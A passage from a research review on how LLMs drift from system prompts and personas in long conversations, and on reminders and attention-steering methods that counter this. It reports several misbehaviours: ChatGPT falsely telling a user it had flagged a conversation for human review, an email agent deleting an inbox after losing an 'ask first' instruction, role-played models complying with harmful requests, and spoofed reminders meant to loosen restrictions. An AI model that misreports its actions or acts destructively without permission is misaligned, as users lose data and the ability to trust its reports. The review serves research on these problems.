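Networks with random weights lost the trace more slowly, with α between about 0.2 and 0.5. In these networks, later tokens pick up information about the prompt and pass it to the tokens after them. Training suppresses this relay within about the first billion tokens of training data, so a trained model depends more on direct attention to the prompt.

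The trace may have faded in Xiang's experiment because the later text came from Wikipedia and gave the model no reason to consult the prompt. Liu's models could still find a code across 32,000 tokens, but their contexts ended with a question that named the river. A model may thus be able to retrieve an instruction that has almost no effect on what it is writing. For example, it could answer "French" when asked which language the system prompt calls for, while still writing in English. Both studies used small models, so this explanation still needs to be tested on large ones.

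### Drift over a conversation

Li and colleagues introduced a way of measuring drift that later studies have adapted. Two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds. One plays the user, and the other is the agent under test. Each of the 100 system prompts comes with a probe question and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French," the program estimates the probability that the answer is in French. To test a given round, the researchers replace the user's message in that round with the probe and score the new answer, leaving the original conversation unchanged.

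In 200 conversations between chatbots with randomly paired system prompts, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less. It also gradually began to comply with the other chatbot's prompt, which it could pick up only from that chatbot's messages.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) replaced the second chatbot with prepared user messages and ran dialogues for more than 100 rounds. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and a vampire. The researchers asked the same test questions at ten points in each dialogue, from an empty history to the full conversation.

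The models lost their characters' knowledge and style over time, and slipped out of role more often. Knowledge and style faded faster when users wanted practical help, such as a recipe, than when they interviewed the character. The longest dialogues ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, well within each model's context limit, so the role was still in the context when the models stopped playing it.

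More recent models drift too. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four models rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In 200 conversations without intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, half of which were the student's. It fell fastest at the start and was still falling at the end. Some of the decline may come from the conversation moving on to topics where symptoms show less, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

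In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained default persists over a long session. For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language may say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python after hours of coding. They took a real session of 9,643 agent steps, copied the context at 12 points, and put questions like this one to 23 models. As a control, they used meaningless text with the same length and turn structure. A judge model rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner. Drift is the control's average score minus the session's.

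| Model | Drift in assistant manner (scale of 0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 0 |
| Command R7B | −0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (added September 2026) | 1.20 |
| GPT-6 (added September 2026) | about 0 |

Seventeen of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points. Neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how much it drifted, and the September additions suggest that newer models aren't reliably steadier. The absolute size of the drift is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by 0.165 points according to the main judge, but five judges disagreed even about the direction. The judges agreed more about which models drift more than others. A count of features such as hedging phrases and expressed preferences, which needs no judge, also showed the drift in the original session.

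In these sessions, drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly rather than growing. Compaction didn't reliably change it. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that drift levels off, both in rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a benchmark of realistic multi-turn conversations. This can happen when each turn removes a share of the existing drift. For example, if each turn removes 20% and then adds 2 units, drift settles at around 10 units.

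Leins and colleagues suggest that their student kept drifting because the friend never restated the student's persona, whereas in a conversation about a task, the other party's requests may keep bringing up the goal. They didn't test this. A plateau can also mean that little of the role is left to lose.

### What models drift towards

In *Persistent Personas?*, the models drifted towards how they behave without a role. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's profile and towards the answers the same model gives without a role. Leins and colleagues excluded mild and default personas from their study because these barely drift, as one would expect if drift is a return to the default.

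The return made the models safer. At first, models in character were more likely than the plain model to comply with harmful requests. As the dialogues went on, they refused more of these requests and approached the plain model's refusal rate. When users interviewed the character, the models also came to refuse more harmless requests.

This result depends on the models having started with characters, including villains, that were less safe than the default, so they became safer as they lost them. Losing an operator's rule that is stricter than the default would make a model less safe. For example, if a model deletes emails by default when the user seems to want them gone, a return to the default undoes the instruction "ask before deleting anything."

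The default behavior can change too. In the dialogues about practical tasks, the quality of general answers eventually fell both for models in character and for the plain model. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the models' default manner about as much as the original session did, but meaningless text didn't. The shift therefore seems to come from real agentic work in general rather than from a particular history.

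In the older study, by Li and colleagues, the chatbots became more like their conversation partner. The partner was following its own instruction, so each of its messages was an example of another way to behave. The user's messages in *Persistent Personas?* were instead ordinary requests and interview questions.

A model's own replies can serve as examples too. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, wrote conversations of up to 50 turns in which the assistant's earlier replies either all followed an instruction or all broke it. In a third version they left the replies as they were. Then they asked a new question and checked whether the model's answer complied. The instructions were simple to verify, such as starting each response with a given word or never using another. For Llama 3 70B, after 50 turns of questions and answers, the compliance rates were:

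| Earlier replies | Instruction never given | Instruction given in the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| All follow it | 59% | 78% |
| Left as they were | 35% | 49% |
| All break it | 9% | 16% |

The model complied 59% of the time when it saw replies that fitted the instruction but had never received the instruction itself, and only 16% of the time when it had received the instruction but saw replies that broke it. Answers complied by chance 35% of the time (middle row), mostly because a typical answer doesn't contain the forbidden word.

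In another set of conversations, made from everyday dialogue, the model followed the instruction 80% of the time after nine replies that broke it and 31% after 49. When the earlier replies followed the instruction, compliance stayed between 89% and 93%. These are older models, and Robinette and colleagues put the instructions in user messages, so a current model with the rule in its system prompt may be less affected.

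The same process can lead two models in conversation to content that neither model's instructions mention. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the numerical representations of its last messages clustered in a region of their own, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions *attractors*, and also found them when they removed the roles of supporter and opponent.

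When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 pulled its partners strongly, and they picked up some of its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners.

Ko and Geiping also describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from discussing philosophy to expressing mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies its partner's tendencies, so a small bias grows with each turn.

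Attractors complicate the idea that models simply fall back on their trained default as instructions lose force. They differ from model to model, which suggests that they come partly from training, yet nobody trained Claude to end conversations in symbols. The findings are consistent with each other if models continue the conversation's pattern. Ordinary user requests bring out the assistant's default because training prepared it for these conditions. A conversation partner with a strong manner moves the model away from that default, as does a long run of the model's own replies.

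Raising an instruction's weight at inference matters most for behaviour that departs from the model's default. When the weight is too small, the model falls back on the default it learned in training, so training still has to make that default good enough to rely on and stable enough to withstand a conversation that pulls away from it.

### Whether falling attention causes the drift

Li and colleagues proposed that drift happens because the system prompt receives less attention as a conversation goes on, but said they had shown only that the two occur together. They measured drift on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but measured attention, which dropped between turns and stayed level within them, in a single head of the 7-billion-parameter version.

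The evidence goes against the simplest version of the claim, that added text weakens the prompt whatever the text contains. In the conversations of Robinette and colleagues, compliance after 50 turns of everyday dialogue was 89% when the earlier replies followed the instruction and 31% when they broke it, although the conversations were almost equally long. The conversations averaged no more than about 3,000 tokens.

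*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested models on summarising 100 documents in at most 300 words. The models largely kept to the limit when everything arrived in one message, but often exceeded it when the same material arrived in ten parts. The amount of user text was the same in both cases, though the ten-part conversations also contained the model's intermediate answers.

A better version of the claim is that particular competing material draws attention away from the prompt. Liu's measurements give this some support. Across 126,473 trials, the attention mass on the sentence with the right code explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how much performance fell, depending on the model, while context length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B performed well until that attention mass fell to about 0.35, below which its performance dropped steeply. But Liu only observed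 attention without changing it, and the task was to find a fact. In contexts without a competing code, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

Changing attention is a stronger test. Xiang found that, early in a model's training, adding a bias to the prompt's attention scores that was large enough to cancel the dilution stopped the prompt's trace from fading. A mild version of this bias also increased compliance with instructions. Li and colleagues reduced drift with split-softmax. So attention to the instruction affects compliance, at least in small or older models.

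The drift may have a cause other than the fall in attention, such as a growing number of replies that break the instruction, and extra weight on the instruction might still help in that case. Xiang found that in multi-turn conversations, a bias that grew with context length tended to improve compliance, but no more than a constant bias with the same average. If the decline in attention were the main cause of drift, the growing bias should have done better, because it offsets the decline as it happens. The trend was slight, so the result is only weak evidence against attention decline as the main cause.

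Ding and colleagues asked models to output a single command with no introduction or formatting, and put this request at the very end of the context, after a coding session. Four Anthropic models broke the instruction more often than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote far longer answers. Newer models often followed strict formats nearly perfectly. Distance can't explain the failures, because the instruction was the most recent text. The session contained thousands of steps written in a different style, and a short exchange that restated the expected behaviour and showed an example of it largely restored compliance.

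Competition from earlier text can also work through attention, since a model can imitate its earlier replies only by attending to them. But this competition makes it harder to maintain an instruction by adding weight. A modest boost, or none, may be enough when the earlier text is neutral filler. When the earlier text contains replies that break the instruction, the boost has to outweigh all of them, and it has to grow with each new one.

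## Repeating the instruction, in experiments and in products

The simplest way to make a boost grow with the conversation is to repeat the instruction every turn. Suppose an instruction has 50 tokens, each turn adds 450 tokens of other text, and all tokens score equally. After fifty turns, an instruction that appears once gets 0.2% of the attention mass. If every turn includes a fresh copy, the copies together get 10% however long the conversation runs. In this simple case, *n* copies have the same effect as one copy with a bias of ln *n*, so fifty copies match a bias of about 3.9.

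Repeating an instruction also changes its position. The newest copy is close to the text the model is about to write, and it comes after most of the replies that may have broken the rule. Either the repetition or the later position could help, and many experiments combine the two.

### Reminding the model every turn

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested repetition as an alternative to SpotLight, their attention-steering method. They built 300 conversations, each with five user queries and five instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. The model's answers stayed in the context, so it grew with each turn. Accuracy fell by about 20% over the five turns when the instructions appeared only at the start, and by about 5% when they appeared in every turn.

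Plain repetition therefore removed about three-quarters of the loss, though SpotLight did better. The test conversations lasted only five turns, so they give little evidence about what happens after fifty.

They also tried moving a safety instruction within a single request. The instruction listed harmful topics and asked the model to answer "I cannot answer" to requests about them. Models did better when it came before the user's request than after, although later instructions had worked better in translation and summarising. Causal masking may explain the difference. It lets the tokens of a request attend to a rule only if the rule comes first, and recognising a harmful request may depend on that attention. If so, a reminder at the end can't fully replace an instruction at the start.

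### One reminder, and what it has to contain

Ding and colleagues tried a single reminder, the *anchor*, which they inserted between a long coding session and the test question. It consists of four short messages totaling about 78 tokens. The first describes the model as an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user, and a scripted reply acknowledges this. The third asks for a one-line shell command without any introduction, and the scripted reply gives only the command.

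One experiment compared the anchor with several other insertions on ten sessions, using Claude Sonnet 5. The placebo insertions had the same four-message format as the anchor but unrelated content, such as converting two kilometres to metres. A judge model scored the answers for assistant manner, as in the drift tests.

| Text added to the session | Mean score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Instruction at the start and again just before the question | 2.99 |
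| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

Any tidy recent exchange raised the score somewhat, and the anchor's wording raised it about 0.9 points more than the unit conversions did. Stating the instruction twice worked as well as the anchor but used about twice as many tokens. The comparison favours the double statement a little, because its second copy always came right before the question, while some of the anchor's scores come from questions asked about 100 messages later. The anchor's score stayed near the maximum even at that distance, whereas the score for a reminder of the session's original goal fell towards the score for no reminder.

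These scores should be read with caution, because one of the test questions is what kind of code the model finds most beautiful, and the anchor already contains a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which nearly supplies the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after meaningless filler and 0.93 after the coding session, so it hadn't drifted, yet it scored 2.77 with the anchor. The anchor imposed a manner that the model's trained default didn't have, rather than returning the model to that default.

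This may also be why the effect lasted. A question about preferences leads the model back to a sentence about preferences, much as a question naming the river led Liu's models back to the river's code.

The gain was less durable in a test of output formats. After 20 drifted sessions, Ding and colleagues asked the model for formats such as a table with an exact header, or ten words reversed and in capitals. The model got the format right 82% of the time with no reminder, 90% with the anchor and 89% with the unit-conversion placebo. Since the placebo mentions neither the assistant's identity nor these formats, the gain probably came from the recent example of terse, disciplined output. This fits Robinette and colleagues' finding that models continue the pattern of their earlier replies. About 100 messages later, most of the gain had gone. The anchor's average gain also fell just short of statistical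 significance after correction for multiple tests.

When Ding and colleagues moved the anchor's identity text from a recent user message to the system prompt, four Anthropic models all scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 2.57 instead of 3.00. The researchers suspect that a recent exchange influences the model more than a static system prompt does. But a user message has less authority than a system prompt under the instruction hierarchy. This lower authority matters only if someone contradicts the reminder.

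### When to remind, and in what words

In September 2026 Leins and colleagues published a comparison that varied the timing and the wording separately, using their simulated student with ADHD. They ran 1,200 conversations, 25 for each combination of six conditions, four models and two levels of symptom severity. Judge models rated the student's symptoms after every fourth turn, seven times per conversation.

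On the fixed schedule, the software sent a reminder after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. On the adaptive schedule, it sent one after any rating from the second to the sixth that differed from the conversation's first rating by about 4.3 points or more.

The shortest reminder was a two-sentence request to remember the persona in the system prompt, without repeating any of it. A longer one repeated the whole persona. A separate monitor model wrote the most elaborate reminder. It read the last four messages, compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones, and wrote two to four sentences on what to change. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

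| Reminder | Schedule | Median number sent | Average rating, first to last | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence pointer | Fixed | 3 | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence pointer | Adaptive | 5 | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 3 | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | Adaptive | 4 | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Written for the situation | Adaptive | 3 | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

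The last column covers only the period after the second rating, because no reminder could have an effect before then. This is why the best condition still lost 7.7 points overall despite the 87% in that column, compared with a loss of 19.9 points without reminders.

The pointer contains none of the persona, and its two sentences hardly change the share of the context that the persona occupies, yet it slowed the decline by about a quarter. This supports the idea that a model can, when prompted, retrieve an instruction it has stopped acting on. But the effect wasn't robust, since the pointer brought no statistically significant improvement for the student with moderate symptoms.

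Adaptive timing did no better than the fixed schedule and used no fewer reminders. Leins and colleagues point out that this kind of trigger can respond only after the drift has happened. A more sensitive or better calibrated trigger might do better.

Each reminder helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule, the average rating rose by 0.8 points across intervals that followed a full-persona reminder and fell by 5.2 points across the others. The second figure includes the steep drop at the start, before any reminder, so it exaggerates the contrast. Each interval contained two of the student's replies, only one of which had a reminder in view. In additional runs with five reminders instead of three, the students kept slightly more of their symptoms. No student in this study received a reminder before every reply, the condition Venkateswaran and Contractor tested.

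The 87% figure is harder to interpret. The monitor worked from the same 18 symptom ratings that the judges used to score the result, so it could steer the student towards a better score. It also drew on recent messages, unlike the fixed reminders, and Leins and colleagues never tried its instructions on a fixed schedule. They call the finding exploratory for these reasons. If it holds up, the students needed help applying the persona to the current topic, and restating the persona gave them only part of that help. The monitor that provided the rest was another trained model, so the gain can't be attributed to salience alone.

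### What reminders cost

A 78-token reminder adds little to a conversation's length. Copying a 4,000-token system prompt into each of fifty turns would add 200,000 tokens, when the copies are meant to counteract the effects of length. Anthropic has a beta feature that avoids this: a system message that the model sees only for the current turn, and that then stays in the history without using tokens. According to Anthropic, developers who build something similar by inserting a reminder into an earlier turn and removing it on the next request invalidate the stored reasoning from every later turn. The benefit of a temporary reminder also fades quickly, if the short-lived gains in the student conversations are typical.

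A model might also habituate, giving a reminder less weight after seeing it forty times. The experiments show no clear sign of this, but neither tested it well. Ding and colleagues found that inserting the anchor every 30 messages made little difference compared with inserting it once, but the anchor's scores were already near the maximum. The students in the other study did slightly better with more reminders, but each reminder was removed after one reply, so they never accumulated.

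Users notice when a repeated instruction interferes with a conversation that needed no correction. Anthropic adds a *long conversation reminder* to some chats with Claude. In the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in April 2026 in *System Prompts*, the company explains that the reminder is meant to help Claude remember its instructions and is added to the end of the user's message. The company instructs Claude to follow the reminder where it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

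Users have complained that this doesn't always work. UX Magazine quotes one whose long conversations kept turning into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. The article is hostile to the feature and relies on users' accounts, so it can't establish how common the problem is. The complaint is plausible, though, because the anchor, which is also a reminder, changed Claude Opus 4.1 even though the model hadn't drifted.

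The model needs judgement to decide whether a reminder is relevant, and the reminder can't supply all of it. The model must also decide whether the reminder is genuine, because a user can type text that looks like a message from Anthropic. The system prompt partly addresses this by stating that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions, so Claude can be suspicious of any that do. This defence works only if Claude still follows that rule late in a long conversation, when it is supposed to need reminders.

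### Long conversations in deployed products

Training the behaviour in may not avoid these drawbacks, because trained behaviour may also weaken in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

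The weights don't change during a conversation, but their effect on the output degrades as the context grows. OpenAI's admission concerns the kind of behaviour that developers train most deliberately, and it matches the finding that trained defaults can shift in long coding sessions. Trained behaviour can therefore weaken, as instructions do. OpenAI did not quantify the decline.

OpenAI later gave a figure for an updated GPT-5, describing it as more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes in May 2026, aimed at risks that emerge gradually. These improvements suggest that developers can reduce the problem. The figures call for some caution because Steven Adler, who formerly led safety research projects at OpenAI, has warned that AI companies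 are more inclined to publish results that flatter them. Santa Clara University quotes his warning in a discussion of OpenAI's claims.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines one such conversation in detail. Allan Brooks gave Adler the full transcripts of almost a month with ChatGPT, over a million words, during which the chatbot encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, it repeatedly assured him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this.

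Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts. Software could use such flags to decide when to insert a reminder or stop the conversation. It is unclear whether a reminder would have helped Brooks. Adler also proposes giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features, which would supply a fact it may have lacked from the first message. The transcripts can't show how much the conversation's length contributed to the other problems. Testing that would require giving Brooks's later messages to the same model in a short conversation and comparing the answers.

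### When the instruction is no longer there

The best-known case in which the instruction itself seems to have disappeared involves an agent with access to Summer Yue's inbox. The public evidence comes from Yue, whose report is the source for both the agent's behaviour and the explanation for it in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. That entry describes an attempt to delete emails, while Goldman (2026) writes in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

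The cause is even less certain. Yue blamed compaction in the post that Willison reproduces. But according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also said she had removed the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files beforehand and may have missed one. CoClaw, a site about the software, notes that OpenClaw's documentation doesn't independently confirm compaction as the cause. If she did miss one, conflicting instructions may be part of the cause.

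If Yue's explanation is right, the case shows a hard limit of attention steering, which can't strengthen an instruction that is no longer in the context. If a summary keeps a vague version, such as "the user wants help tidying the inbox", steering strengthens the vague version. Repetition can restore the original wording if software stores it outside the conversation. A confirmation step built into the delete command would be safer still, since it doesn't depend on the instruction staying in the context.

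Compaction doesn't always do such damage. Ding and colleagues examined 169 compactions in their 57 coding sessions and found that the average drift in assistant manner changed by −0.03 points on a scale of 0 to 3, within the 0.08 margin they had set in advance as too small to matter. Compaction is therefore no substitute for a reminder, even though it removes much of the text that might cause the drift. Their result is compatible with Yue's account, because a summary can preserve the general style of a session and still omit one sentence about asking first.

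*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, October 2026) shows experimentally what happens when an agent loses an instruction but keeps the conversation. The agent, called Paul, ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customised version of OpenClaw. After a series of automated "heartbeat" checks, it stopped answering as Paul and spoke of Paul as someone else. This failure never occurred in 46 tests with Paul's instructions still in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation, which counts against the obvious explanation that the repetitive checks caused drift.

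The cause was a software fault. The program sent Paul's instructions when it started a session but left them out whenever it resumed one. This cut the system prompt from 44,654 characters to 27,478 but didn't affect the conversation history. Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault and saw at least one sign of failure in 37 of 40 sessions. When the instructions were present on every turn, no signs of failure appeared in 20 sessions. Increasing the number of heartbeat checks from one to fifteen didn't make failure more likely.

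Restoring the instructions made the agent answer as Paul again in all ten sessions that tested this. In all five cases where the instructions went missing and returned within a single conversation, the agent treated Paul as a third party while they were missing and answered as Paul on the next turn, when they returned. This is strong evidence that the presence of the instructions controlled the behaviour, at least for this model and software.

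The history could sometimes replace the missing instructions. When the previous exchange was a conversation with a person that had many references to Paul's character, the agent did not fail this way in any of 20 sessions. When it was a single heartbeat check instead, the agent failed in all ten sessions. Fraile Navarro can't say whether the check caused the failures because it was automated or because it contained so little of Paul's character. When the agent lost the persona, it generally went back to its trained identity as Claude.

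The failure was often invisible. In the original incident, the user contradicted the agent and it seemed to recover. Fraile Navarro repeated that correction in the 37 failed sessions, and normal conversation resumed in 13. When later asked who they were, only one of 18 agents that had seemed to recover answered as Paul, while all 17 that had kept their instructions did. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring scheme behind those counts after coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave similar results (none of 18 and 15 of 17).

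We can't estimate from reported cases how often deployed systems lose their instructions, partly because nobody reports an agent that seems to work normally. In the old version of Paul's software, 9 of the 37 failed replies would never have reached the user, because the program discarded messages that contained only a heartbeat acknowledgement. Dramatic failures also get disproportionate attention, especially when the victim is prominent, such as a director of alignment. Even a complete list of failures would not include the number of long conversations in which nothing went wrong. The 37 in 40 has a known denominator, but it is the failure rate once the software has dropped the instructions, and how often software does that is unknown. After another user reported the same fault, OpenClaw's developers changed the default so that the software sends the instructions again on every turn.

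## Experiments that increase attention to instructions

Unlike repetition, attention steering adds no text to the context. Li and colleagues compared the two in 2024 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, now an old model. They also tested *classifier-free guidance*, which changes the output probabilities rather than attention.

Guidance compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt. If *w* is the next token, *s* the system prompt and *c* the conversation so far, the adjusted prediction is

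$$\log\hat p(w\mid c,s)=\log p(w\mid c)+\alpha\left[\log p(w\mid c,s)-\log p(w\mid c)\right]$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate whatever difference the system prompt makes. Suppose the next word must be "Bonjour" or "Hello", and "Bonjour" has a probability of 0.5 with the French instruction and 0.1 without it. With α = 2, guidance raises it to 0.9.

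A researcher can make any of these methods look good by turning up its strength so far that the model obeys the instruction but does little else well. Li and colleagues therefore asked the chatbot general-knowledge questions from MMLU mid-conversation and compared the methods at settings that reduced accuracy by the same amount. The conversations ran for eight rounds and covered all twenty ordered pairs of five system prompts.

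For the same loss in general performance, split-softmax kept compliance at least as high as repetition did, without using up context. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly after that. Split-softmax was strongest in the early rounds and repetition in the later ones.

Guidance may fade because it can only amplify an existing difference. If a long English conversation has weakened the instruction so much that it raises the probability of "Bonjour" only from 0.05 to 0.1, guidance with the same α = 2 gives 0.19. Repetition adds new copies of the instruction as the conversation grows, whereas under split-softmax the prompt's share of attention still falls, only more slowly. Li and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but repetition was already ahead by the end of eight rounds, which is a short conversation.

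### Instructions that a program can check

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight, which raises the share of attention on the instruction towards a target, on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Granite and Mistral families. They set the target to 10% throughout. As baselines, they used each model without steering and each model with PASTA applied to 75 selected attention heads.

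Two of their tests use instructions that a program can verify. IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three instructions each, and ManyIFEval has 1,000 prompts with ten. A prompt counts as a success only if the model follows every instruction in it. A third test, HotpotQA, asks questions that require combining two facts scattered among ten paragraphs. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

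| Test | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all instructions followed | 43% | 44% | 51% |
| ManyIFEval, all instructions followed | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| HotpotQA, exact answer | 50% | 52% | 55% |

Venkateswaran and Contractor report an average relative gain of 26% for the first two tests. This figure seems to pool them, since the results for individual models work out to gains of about 18% on IFEval and 35% on ManyIFEval, or 8 and 6 percentage points in absolute terms. Given ten instructions, the steered models still broke at least one in more than three-quarters of cases. Larger models also improved, with Llama 3.1 70B going from 45% to 54% on IFEval and Qwen2.5 72B from 49% to 55%.

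The HotpotQA result is less useful than it looks because the experiment boosted the two supporting facts, which requires knowing in advance which text matters.

In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by 18.2% on average without steering and by 9.3% with SpotLight. Granite 3.1 8B did best, as its loss shrank from 22.1% to 6.3%. Repeating the instructions every turn left a loss of about 5%, so it slowed the decline at least as well as SpotLight, though from a lower level of accuracy. Combining the two methods brought further improvement.

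The researchers also boosted their safety instruction, which prescribes the reply "I cannot answer". On 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark, SpotLight increased refusals of any kind by 6.2% on average and refusals in the prescribed words by 9.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9.4% and 28.3%. The boost therefore worked partly by getting models that had already learned to refuse many harmful requests to use the operator's wording.

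ComplexBench combines tasks such as role-play and creative writing with several kinds of constraint. On this benchmark, SpotLight helped most with constraints on structure, such as templates and punctuation, and somewhat with those on topic and style. It did not improve results on requirements to be helpful or supportive, which are closer to what people usually mean by alignment than punctuation rules are.

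### Tone, persona, knowledge

Guardieiro and colleagues tested a different mix of behaviours in 15 tasks: six on emotions, four on an assigned persona that seeks power or wealth, two on factual questions, one on completing toxic text politely, and two on harmful requests. Each task has an instruction of about one sentence, such as to answer as if feeling sad. They mainly tested Llama 3 8B and scored it by the share of answers that showed the target behaviour.

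| Task type | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.160 | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Emotion | 0.043 | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Factual questions | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| Less toxic completion | 0.050 | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Harmful requests ("jailbreak") | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |

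In every row but the last, the plain instruction produces most of the improvement. It raises the persona score from 0.160 to 0.860, and InstABoost adds another 0.065. InstABoost adds more for emotions, mostly on those where the plain instruction scored low. Fear rose from 0.50 to 0.92 and joy from 0.38 to 0.66, while surprise was already at 1.00.

InstABoost did not improve answers to factual questions, because an instruction to answer correctly contains no facts for extra attention to bring out. Its toxicity score was slightly below that of the plain instruction, but the difference was within the margin of error. Results were similar on a second model, Gemma 7B, where emotion scores rose from 0.89 to 0.99 on average and scores for factual questions hardly changed.

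An emotional tone clearly differs from how an assistant normally writes, and the instruction makes that difference explicit. The gains occur where we would expect if added weight mainly helps a model do things it can already do but tends not to.

### When the model stops answering the question

The theory of competing rules predicts that a strong boost also suppresses the user's question. To test this, Guardieiro and colleagues used a judge model to rate answers from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance (whether the answer engages with the question at all).

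Attention steering mostly preserved fluency, while methods that edit activations directly often produced repetitive or incoherent text at high strength. Relevance dropped steeply as SpotLight's target rose. When asked to define art in a sad tone, the model gave a sad definition at a target of 20%, but at 40% it only described how sad it was. With InstABoost, relevance declined slightly as the multiplier rose from 3 to 19.

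But InstABoost doesn't avoid the problem entirely. In one printed example, a model steered towards sadness is asked for the world's longest river. It writes mournfully about all that has been lost and hasn't named a river by the time the text is cut off, whereas the model with only the plain instruction names the Nile. The relevance score also doesn't measure correctness, so it can miss part of the damage.

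Venkateswaran and Contractor judged SpotLight much more favorably, concluding that steering maintains or improves quality. In their tests, a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, rated the steered answers higher about half the time or more on every task.

Differences in set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. Venkateswaran and Contractor kept the target at 10%. Guardieiro and colleagues tuned it between 10% and 30%, choosing the setting that steered most successfully while keeping fluency acceptable, so the tuning did not penalise a loss of relevance. Their steepest losses come from a sweep that went above 30%. The instructions also differ. A model told to express sadness can do so while ignoring the question, but a model told to avoid commas still has to write about something.

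The two papers also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Venkateswaran and Contractor show that an extreme attention target produces incoherent output. On WildJailbreak, raising the target made the models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that sounded dangerous. At a 10% target, the effect on harmless requests was small, with an average improvement of 2% on this benchmark and a 2% decline on another. PASTA did far worse, causing Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to refuse every harmless request in the set.

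In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim measured how many correct answers were lost when they steered a model to follow instructions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems with an instruction about the answer's format, and scored the format and the mathematics separately. They also ran IFEval.

| Method | IFEval | Format correct | Mathematics correct |
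|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, *c* = 0.01 | 66.7% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, *c* = 0.1 | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 59.7% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |

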